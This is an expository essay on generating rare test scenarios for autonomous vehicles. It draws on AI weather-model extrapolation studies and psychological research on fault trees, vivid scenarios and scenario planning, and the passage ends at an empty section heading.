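Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Risk*, trained a model on recorded vehicle movements from German highways and from streets in Boston and Singapore. The model learned to compress a traffic scene into a short list of numbers, z, and to turn any such list back into a set of vehicle paths. Small changes to z produce slightly different traffic that still moves roughly like real traffic.

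A language model then reads a description of the scene, identifies vehicles that might come into conflict, and decides what kind of danger to create. It expresses this decision as a set of weights, w, in a formula:

total penalty(z) = w₁ × penalty₁(z) + w₂ × penalty₂(z) + …

One penalty gets smaller as the sideways gap between two cars narrows, so giving it a large weight favours an aggressive cut-in. Another discourages jerky, unnatural motion. The program changes z step by step to minimise the total, then converts the result into vehicle paths. In a car park scene, the language model raised one car's speed by 2 metres per second so that the car cut in from the right rear.

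Wang and colleagues compared this method with the traffic model alone and with random changes to its output. They counted a scenario as "long-tail" if it passed thresholds for three measures of closeness, such as the time left before a collision.

| Method | Long-tail scenarios | Realism of paths | Match with real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic model alone | 17.0% | 53.9% | 49.8% |
| With random changes | 21.6% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
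| With language model | 22.8% | 52.3% | 51.1% |

The language model produced only slightly more long-tail scenarios than random changes did. Its clearer advantage was that the traffic stayed more realistic. "Long-tail" was defined by how close the vehicles come to each other, not by how unusual the situation is, so ordinary tailgating could qualify while a rare obstacle 100 metres away would not.

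The collision rates are even less informative. Vehicles collided in 97.1% of the trials that the language model had made extremely challenging and in 96.2% of the "relatively safe" baseline trials. With 120 trials in total, that difference is about one collision at most. The language model did change the traffic, since the average gap between vehicles shrank from 3.03 metres to 0.30 metres, but the baseline collision rate was already too high to rise much further.

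A high collision rate therefore means little without the rate for ordinary traffic. Even with that comparison, the collision rate measures only how dangerous the scenarios are for a particular driver. *A Taxonomy and Comprehensive Survey of Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists realism and diversity as separate qualities that need their own measures. A generator could score 100% by repeating one unavoidable crash 800 times, but engineers would learn nothing from the repeats.

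### Recombination and extrapolation

These generators can produce scenes that nobody has recorded, though most of their published examples are new arrangements of familiar things. Snow on palm trees looks convincing even if no training video shows it, because snow settles on a palm leaf much as it does on other leaves. The pedestrian, the truck and the blocking vehicle in ScenGE's scenario are also ordinary. Such *recombination* suits black swans that arise from unforeseen combinations of known conditions.

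*Extrapolation* is harder. It means predicting how things behave under conditions that the training data do not cover, where a different process may take over.

A generative model trained on recordings of cars in shallow puddles might draw deep water realistically but still keep the car on the road. The recordings show spray and some drag, but nothing that indicates a car will float. Suppose a car weighs 2,000 kg and has a flat, watertight underside of 9 square metres. Water below the underside supports none of the car's weight. When the water rises 11 cm above that level, it supports about half the weight, and the tyres lose about half their grip. At 22 cm, the car floats.

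Weather forecasting is a better test of extrapolation than driving. Like a world model, an AI weather model is trained on past records to predict the next state from the present one. Researchers can remove a type of event from those records, retrain the model, and compare its forecasts of such events with what happened.

### A weather model that never trained on strong hurricanes

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran this experiment with FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres.

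They trained versions of the model on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. For a control version, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms. For two others, they removed strong storms from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

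| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About as good |
| Strong tropical storms removed everywhere | Storms rarely got below 980 hPa, and already strong ones weakened |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean | Storms in that ocean intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is an example of the third row. Its winds increased by 85 mph within a day. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, and none had its central pressure falling below 980 hPa in five days. People relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecasts were unreliable.

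The usual measures of average accuracy did not reveal this failure either. The version that could not forecast the worst storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weak storms.

The version trained without strong tropical cyclones failed to predict them even though its training data contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from temperature differences in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released when water vapour condenses. Examples of the first process did not help the model predict the second. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, because they work in the same way, but only partly. In the Western Pacific, the version trained without that ocean's strong storms matched the fully trained one on only 3 of 13 storms.

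Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical law, the balance between pressure and wind around a storm's centre. Even the fully trained model violated it within about 200 km of the centre, at least as clearly as the version trained without strong storms. So the better forecasts did not come from following this law more closely. Sun and colleagues think the main difference was that one version had comparable storms to learn from.

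The researchers tested one fairly old model and one type of weather, because training 25 versions was expensive. They expected newer models to have the same limitation, since those models learn in much the same way.

### Newer models and record-breaking weather

Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues later compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on weather that broke local records, in a global assessment described in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026). The AI models underestimated both how often the weather broke records and by how much, and their errors grew as the margins widened. Zhang's team took this as a sign that such models cannot extrapolate well.

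Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute that conclusion because those AI models gave a single forecast instead of a range of possibilities. Suppose the local record is 42°C, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 44°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error will forecast the average, 41°C. If researchers then grade it only on the days that reached 44°C, its forecast will always be 3°C too low, even though its odds are exactly right. A fairer test would measure the probability the model gives to breaking the record.

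They applied this test to four AI models that produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that together express probabilities. For heat and cold records set on land in 2022, these models beat the leading physics-based ensemble at almost every forecast length and margin. For heat, their advantage grew at larger margins, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme.

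In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found the same for heat in every region they examined, and weather station readings confirmed it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) re-examined the three single-forecast models that Zhang's team tested. It applied the same statistical recalibration to every model's forecasts, after which two of the three AI models were the most informative about extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. Much of the apparent failure on records therefore came from how researchers scored the forecasts.

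Results for tropical cyclones are mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested recent AI ensembles on 178 storms. The best one predicted a storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 on which the two could be compared. But the AI models tended to underestimate peak winds. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 papers and concluded that physics-based models keep their advantage on record-breaking events, though on narrow evidence. Its formal review excluded preprints, so it probably gives little weight to the newest ensembles.

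The good results on heat are consistent with the hurricane experiment, because a local record is a much easier kind of novelty for a model to handle. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined a record as the most extreme value for one grid square in one calendar month. A temperature that breaks the May record in one place may be normal there in July, or normal in May somewhere farther south. A model can learn from those cases, just as FourCastNet learned from storms in another ocean. None of these later studies removed a whole class of events from the training data, so they don't show how the newer models would handle a process absent from that data.

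### Using physics where the data run out

Weather researchers also generate extreme events deliberately. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that can calculate how each small change in the starting conditions affects the outcome, and adjusted those conditions until the storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US coast in 2012. The changes were small, but the resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar storms by altering four other Atlantic hurricanes.

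The track recombines two real storms, so it is fairly easy to believe. The credibility of the extreme pressure depends more on whether the weather model is still accurate for such an intense storm, and emergency planners would want to check the pressure with an independent physics-based model.

Sun and colleagues propose a similar division of labour. A fast AI model would estimate which simulations are heading towards a rare extreme, and a slower physics-based model would calculate what happens in them. Researchers could then add the resulting storms to the AI model's training data. Developers of driverless cars could do the same with floods. A language model could suggest a flooded road, a world model could generate the camera images, and a physics calculation could determine when the car would lose its grip and start to float.

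## How well do people imagine unusual cases?

Even when software generates the scenarios, people largely determine what it can generate. They choose which disturbances a simulator includes, write the prompts for a world model and fill the library that a language model draws on. They often supply the probabilities too. Psychologists have found that people doing this kind of work give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has listed and too much to possibilities that have been described vividly.

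Some of the early evidence comes from floods. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) quote the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They had trouble imagining floods that had never happened, and the worst recent flood seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about.

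### The car that will not start

A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to assess nuclear plants and other complex systems. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested what happens when a tree is incomplete, using a familiar failure, a car that will not start.

The full tree had six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh category, "All Other Problems", was a *catch-all*, a category for any causes or events not listed elsewhere. Students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimated how many delays each category caused.

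Two other groups of students received trees with three branches missing. Every group read in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. Leaving out the ignition branch does not make ignition failures less common, so the students should have assigned the share of each missing branch to the catch-all.

| Share of starting failures (%) | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief branch (29 students) | No battery, fuel or engine branch (26 students) |
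|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| Catch-all | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Catch-all if the missing shares had moved there | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. For students whose tree lacked those branches, the catch-all branch should have risen by 39.0 points, but it rose by only 6.2. The rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine because they were still on the page. With the other incomplete tree, the catch-all should have risen by 53.3 points but rose by 14.9.

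Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, made the same error. Sixteen who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches gave the catch-all 21.5%. It should have been 44.1%, judging by the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to the catch-all, while students with the same tree moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found a similar result. People who knew more about the subject still failed to adjust fully, though they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

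The "correct" figures in these experiments come from other people's estimates, not from garage records. The results therefore show that judgements depend on what is on the list, but they don't show which judgements are right. People who saw the full tree may have overestimated the causes it named. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was presented as two branches.

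A second study repeated the main result and also found, more worryingly, that people who saw an incomplete tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list of hazards may therefore make the whole system look safer, as well as distorting the comparison between hazards.

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo reported the same bias among managers in 1988. Later, Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for it:

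- *Availability*: causes that are not on the list do not come to mind.
- *Ambiguity*: people do think of a missing cause but file it under a branch that is still there. Someone might count a loose cable as a battery problem, for example.
- *Credibility*: people assume that whoever drew the tree would have given any important cause its own branch, so "everything else" must be minor.

To separate these explanations, the researchers varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately observed which causes people came up with and how they categorised them. Availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem when causes or categories were unclear. Credibility, the most innocent explanation, accounted for none of the shortfall. If people had merely been trusting the tree's designer, a warning that the designer was fallible might have been enough to correct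 their estimates.

Test teams face a slightly different task, because they have to name missing causes, while the experiments mostly measured how much weight people give to them. But a team that has written 50 scenarios also has to make a catch-all estimate of how much of the danger lies outside them. If the team puts it at 5%, these results suggest that the figure is probably too low, but they don't show by how much.

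### What experienced engineers overlooked

Slovic and colleagues collected examples of hazards that experts had missed. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems and took the wrong actions, partly because of poor training and a badly designed control room.

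Before these accidents, engineers knew about fires, cables, cabin pressure and confused operators, but they had not worked out how one part of the system would affect another. Slovic and colleagues picked the cases afterwards, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts miss an interaction compared with a single cause. The cases do show that someone can list every component involved in an accident and still not foresee it.

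### Dramatic dangers come to mind first

People who list hazards from memory produce a biased sample. They tend to judge an event as frequent if examples are easy to recall or imagine, a rule of thumb that psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. It often works because common events are usually easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to compare causes of death in the United States. Students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. They also thought botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, killed more people than lightning, although lightning killed 52 times as many. In general, people overestimated rare causes and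 underestimated common ones. Some of this pattern could arise because uncertain people tend to avoid extreme numbers, but that doesn't explain why they ranked a rare, dramatic cause above a more common, less dramatic one.

News coverage may be part of the reason. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of the estimates with a year's reporting in two US newspapers. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease. The correlation between estimated deaths and deaths reported in the papers was about 0.70. After the researchers controlled for the true death rates, it rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. The correlation does not prove that the papers caused the errors, because editors may print what readers already care about.

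Lichtenstein and colleagues then told people about these biases and asked them to avoid them, but this didn't help. Simply reminding a test team to think beyond the headlines probably won't help much either.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a short questionnaire to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. Their average answer was 0.47%, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from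 dominating.)

The more detailed event cannot be the more probable one. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A, given B) ≤ P(B).

An invasion and a suspension of relations can't be more probable together than a suspension alone, since relations might also break down for other reasons. Judging a combination to be more probable than one of its parts is the *conjunction fallacy*. Students made a similar error when they gave an average probability of 2.2% to a North American flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood.

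A good objection to these examples is that different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. An analyst who hadn't thought of Poland might estimate 0.14% and, when reminded of it, raise the estimate for any suspension of relations to well above 0.47%. If so, the group given the short question erred by overlooking an important route to the outcome, and the group given the story may have been quite reasonable. The forecasting figures alone can't rule this out.

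Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids the objection by asking the same people both questions. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack. The second group is part of the first, yet 65% of the students gave it the higher percentage.

Some psychologists have argued that such answers reflect the everyday meanings of words like "probability" and "and", not bad reasoning. But one of Tversky and Kahneman's tests didn't depend on the meaning of either word. Students were asked to bet on a sequence of colours appearing somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The shorter sequence is the better bet, because the longer one can't appear without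 it. Yet 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one, which has a more typical share of greens.

The error rate still depends heavily on wording. Changing "what percentage" to "how many of the 100 participants" in the health question cut it from 65% to 25%. It fell to 11% when students also had to first estimate how many of the men were over 55. Evidently, people can get this right when the question makes them picture one group inside another. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to provoke the error, so the rates don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary planning.

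### Imagining an event makes it seem more likely

A story can be persuasive without containing a logical trap. Earlier studies found that people who explain how something might happen then judge it more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) suspected that just imagining an event might have the same effect, by making it easier to bring to mind again. In an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election, imagining Jimmy Carter winning raised the students' estimates of his chances.

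Other researchers found the same effect with more personal events. People who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining an event also affected behaviour, as homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later. None of these people had learned anything new about elections, arrests or television.

Professional expertise does not seem to protect against this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured political experts' forecasts over about 20 years and published the results in a 2005 book. One chapter describes exercises in which the experts worked through scenarios of how events might unfold. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, especially to experts as compared with educated non-specialists. The effect was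 also stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. The probabilities people gave to alternative scenarios added up to well over 100%, and more detail pushed the total higher still.

Tetlock had divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises misled them more. Once they saw that their numbers were contradictory, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes tended to move towards the ones they had made during the exercise. Limited evidence suggests that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes.

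Hedgehogs have a different weakness. Tetlock and Lebow's 2001 paper, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that professional observers of world politics with strong theoretical commitments and a preference for settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. Such people would be hard to fool with a colourful scenario, but would also be a poor choice for thinking up unusual ones.

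### How splitting an event inflates the total

Suppose an analyst is forecasting how a border dispute will stand in five years. The analyst first estimates a 50% chance of a settlement, 30% of a stalemate and 20% of a war, which add up to 100%. The analyst then imagines two ways each outcome could come about and estimates the probability of each one separately.

| Outcome | First estimate | Route 1 | Route 2 | Sum of routes |
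|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 50% | 30% | 27% | 57% |
| Stalemate | 30% | 20% | 17% | 37% |
| War | 20% | 15% | 13% | 28% |
| Total | 100% | | | 122% |

No single number in the table looks foolish. The trouble is that each route seems a few points more likely once the analyst has pictured it, and the small excesses add up. If n scenarios exclude one another and cover every possibility, their true probabilities add up to 1. If the analyst overestimates each by an amount e, the judged probabilities add up to

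1 + n × e.

With six routes and an average excess of about 3.7 percentage points, the estimated probabilities add up to 122%. With 20 routes and the same average excess, they would add up to 174%. Splitting the same possible futures into more routes raises the total because the analyst has more probabilities to overestimate.

The findings on causes of death suggest another reason for the excess. People tend to overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones, so if a common outcome is split into ten rare ones, they would overestimate each of the ten instead of underestimating the original.

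### Why the same people make both errors

In both the fault-tree experiments and Tetlock's exercises, people gave more weight to possibilities that somebody had spelled out. They underrated possibilities in the first and overrated them in the second, and much of that difference comes from the arithmetic of the task. Answers to the fault-tree question had to add up to 100, so the named causes could gain only at the expense of the catch-all. Tetlock's experts didn't have to keep to a fixed total, so the sum rose instead.

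The forecasters in Istanbul fit the same pattern. They gave more weight to a route to the outcome when it was spelled out than when a general description covered it without naming it. This is true whether the group whose question left out Poland guessed too low or the group whose question mentioned it guessed too high.

This can distort a test programme in both directions at once. Suppose, as before, that a car meets a flooded fast road once every 2 million miles. In one flood out of 20 there is also a power cut that has put out the traffic lights, and in one of ten such cases a police officer is waving cars onto the wrong side of the road. The complete scene is easy to picture and would make a convincing slide in a meeting. It occurs once every 400 million miles:

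2 million × 20 × 10 = 400 million.

This scene also accounts for only one flood in 200. A team that builds it and fixes whatever goes wrong may feel that it has dealt with flooding, even though the other 199 floods look different. Each added detail makes the story more persuasive but less probable, so the story covers less of the danger.

The scene could still help find faults. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were good for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible. They objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. Scenario planners have developed methods meant to correct both errors, but a tester who relies on unaided judgement has little protection against them.

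Even when experts give a range instead of a single number, the range is often too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges meant to have a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value falls outside 20% to 50% of the time. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been as reliable as intended and the engineers' errors independent, this would have happened only one time in 128.

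## Do scenario planning and similar methods correct these errors?

Advocates of scenario planning expect it to counter both errors. Working out several contrasting futures should reveal possibilities that nobody had listed and keep one vivid story from dominating the discussion. Experiments show that the method changes what people recommend but give little evidence that it makes their judgements more accurate. Engineers looking for hazards in a particular machine can also use narrower techniques.

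### From driving forces to four futures

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scenario planning procedure in eight stages. A robotaxi company could use it to decide how much to invest in cities that flood.

1. The group agrees on the question.
2. It lists *driving forces*, the things that could change the answer, such as rainfall, spending on drains, insurance prices and the attitude of regulators.
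3. It groups related forces into clusters and draws arrows from causes to effects. Heavier rain and neglected drains, for example, both lead to more flooded roads.
4. For each cluster, it picks two outcomes that are extreme but still plausible, such as 2 or 40 days of flooded roads a year.
5. It ranks the clusters by how uncertain they are and how much they matter, and keeps the top two.
6. It combines the two outcomes of one cluster with the two outcomes of the other, which gives a grid of four futures.
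7. It notes the main features of each future.
8. It writes a story about how each future comes about.

The group then checks each plan against all the futures. A plan is *robust* if it is useful in most of them and wasteful in none. The company might find that better water sensors pay off in all four futures, while a large depot in a flood-prone city pays off in only one. It could then buy the sensors and rent a small depot until it knows more.

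The grid keeps only four of the 64 combinations that six clusters with two outcomes each allow. Four scenarios may be enough for a strategy discussion, but they are far too few for a test suite. The scenarios also depend on what participants have recently read or heard. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which showing people a biased view of the business world dramatically changed the scenarios they developed.

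### Why planners leave out probabilities

Scenario planners usually decline to say how probable each future is. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) argue in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that probabilities are legitimate only where people can list every possibility. People can do that for the roll of a die but not for city transport in 2050, because nobody has thought of some of the events that will shape it. If planners divide 100% of the probability among four scenarios, they leave none for those events.

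Forecasters object that a scenario without a probability can never turn out to be wrong, so nobody can learn from experience which planners judge well. Decisions also need at least a rough probability. Suppose the robotaxi company could spend $1 million on sensors that would save it $20 million in one future and nothing in the other three. If p is the probability of that future, the purchase pays on average when

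p × $20 million > $1 million, which means p > 5%.

A company that buys the sensors to save money is acting as if the probability were above 5%, even if its planners won't name a number. It only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below 5%, not estimate it precisely.

Forecasters can leave room for unlisted events by adding a catch-all category. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that acknowledging such events doesn't stop them from being a surprise. The fault-tree experiments also suggest that people would assign too little probability to the catch-all.

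People asked for "plausible" outcomes may still think about probable ones. In the 2025 study, Derbyshire and colleagues asked 264 university graduates recruited online to give a high and a low value for coronavirus deaths in England in a coming month and for the median UK house price a year ahead. Everyone saw the current figures and diagrams of the causes. One group had to give "surprising" values, another "plausible" ones and a third "probable" ones.

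For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged about £193,000 in the "surprising" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £76,000 in the "probable" group. The result for deaths is less reliable. With a simple diagram, the average gap was 39,935 deaths for "surprising" and only 4,032 for "plausible", but with a complex diagram the gaps were almost equal. The answers with the simple diagram also varied so much that a few very large numbers could have produced the difference.

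Asking for surprising values is an easy change to make in a workshop and seems worth trying. But the experiment measured how wide the ranges were, which doesn't establish how accurate they were.

### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

People's ranges are usually too narrow, so a method that widened them would often help. Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher and scenario planner, tested whether a scenario exercise would do so in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). MBA students chose business quantities that interested them, such as a profit margin or a market share. Before and after the exercise, they gave a best estimate and a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Their ranges were wider afterwards. The study had no control group, so some of the widening may have come from thinking about the question again.

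Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias to offset another. A detailed story makes an unlikely future seem more probable than it is, as in the conjunction fallacy, which leads people to widen ranges that were too narrow. If so, the method might improve the ranges while making people's probability estimates for each story less accurate.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, reached the opposite conclusion about confidence. They gave 186 psychology students no scenario, one scenario or two to read, then asked them to forecast a quantity, such as the murder rate in Chicago or the world's population, over the next 50 years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios didn't make them less confident than reading one.

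These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Schoemaker inferred confidence from the width of people's ranges. Kuhn and Sniezek asked people directly how confident they were and measured their uncertainty separately. The number and type of scenarios did affect that uncertainty. Someone who reads about two possible futures could widen a range and then feel more confident that the range is right.

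Presenting a best case next to a worst case can backfire. According to *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who worked from one scenario made more extreme forecasts in its direction, and were more confident in them, if they had also seen the opposite scenario.

Schoemaker's explanation remains in doubt. Derbyshire and colleagues mentioned in a 2023 paper that they had failed to reproduce the 1993 findings in a similar experiment. Schoemaker objected to how they had used the 1993 paper, and they agreed in a reply that it had not directly tested the explanation.

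In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in another way (Meissner and Wulf, 2013, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*). For example, a manager might approve a plan with an 80% chance of success but reject the same plan when told it has a 20% chance of failure. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves.

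### Experts judging real investments

Organisations use scenarios to inform experts and managers, rather than the students who are convenient to study. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied three workshops at US transport agencies. The participants, who included company owners, transport executives and government planners, judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon.

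Before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of professions in every group. Each group spent the morning discussing its own scenario and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the votes. The experts answered the original questions again after each session.

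In the first two workshops, average confidence barely changed. At an ocean port, for example, it was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after the experts had seen all the scenarios. Yet 69.5% of the individual judgements had changed, with some experts becoming more confident and others less. These changes largely cancelled out, so there was no sign that the workshops reduced general overconfidence.

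Discussing a single scenario moved experts' judgements towards the investments that suited it. Among the judgements at the port that changed after the morning session, 47.2% became more favourable to the investment. The share was 62.9% for investments that the group had judged useful in its scenario and 31.4% for those it had judged wasteful. Part of this difference is circular, because the experts who changed their minds had also voted on which investments were useful. But experts were assigned to scenarios at random, and being assigned a scenario is no evidence that it will happen. The shift resembles the effect that imagining a Carter victory had on students' election forecasts. Experts were less likely to change judgements they had been certain about, and changed only 36.5% of them.

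In the third workshop, 27 experts chose investment strategies for 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, received 65.2% of the recommendations before the workshop and 50.1% afterwards, while the two most flexible strategies together rose from 19.7% to 34.5%. This is the most encouraging result for scenario planning, because flexibility is a sensible response to an unpredictable future. But the questionnaire described how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the desired answer. The statistical tests also treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people.

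The workshops had no control groups, because the agencies needed every expert's opinion for their own planning. None of these studies, whether with students or experts, measured whether organisations later coped better with surprises. Phadnis and colleagues mention an earlier study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may be more likely to pay for scenario exercises.

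### Scenarios that nobody used

Organisations can also produce good scenarios and then do nothing with them. Shell is usually cited as a success, but according to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025), the company ignored its first set of scenarios, including one that anticipated the jump in oil prices. A small group of planners in London had developed them without involving enough senior leaders. Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant, but they had more influence because senior leaders had helped produce them.

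Two other cases show different obstacles. At a large US transport company, managers held lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to present their scenarios to top executives, because they feared the stories would look like fiction next to ordinary data. At a city water utility, planners handed their scenarios to operational managers, most of whom didn't know what to do with them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people were interested.

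Leaders sometimes reject scenarios they find unwelcome. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team from outside the centre's leadership developed three scenarios. In one, NASA worked closely with commercial and international partners. At a retreat in 2006, the leaders rejected these scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre's traditional role. Many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. The idea of working with partners still gradually influenced the centre's strategy, and in 2020 SpaceX carried NASA astronauts to the space station.

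*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) describes a company whose managers already knew its strategy was failing. In interviews before the scenario exercise, they also said they lacked the skills to diversify, that the board should decide, and that there were still years to spare. Wright and colleagues think frightening scenarios make such avoidance worse unless the exercise also finds an acceptable alternative.

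Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend involving leaders, choosing plans that leave room to change course, and watching for early signs of each scenario. In their example, a chemical producer tested its Asian supply-chain strategy against four scenarios. Three years later, projects that suited most of the scenarios were going ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. The advice is sensible, but it comes from their own experience with clients and case studies, and Schoemaker founded a scenario-planning company. For a test team, the advice suggests that each scenario should have a named person who must act on the result.

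### Assuming that the failure has happened

*Prospective hindsight* is a simpler technique in which the group assumes that the project has already failed and explains why, rather than asking what might go wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein turned this into a workshop exercise called the *premortem*, in which each person writes down reasons for the failure before anyone discusses them. Writing alone first lets junior staff raise doubts they might not mention in a meeting.

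Advocates often say that the technique improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes by 30%. The figure traces to *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, J. Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They separated two features of hindsight, the event being in the past and its outcome being certain, and found that certainty was the important one. People gave longer explanations, with more references to specific events, when they took the outcome as definite than when it was only possible.

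The 30% therefore measures how many reasons people produced, not how many were correct. A team that lists 13 causes of failure instead of 10 has gained little if the extra three just reword the first ten. Explaining a failure also tends to make it seem more likely, so a premortem is better for collecting possible causes than for estimating their probability.

### Making a near miss worse

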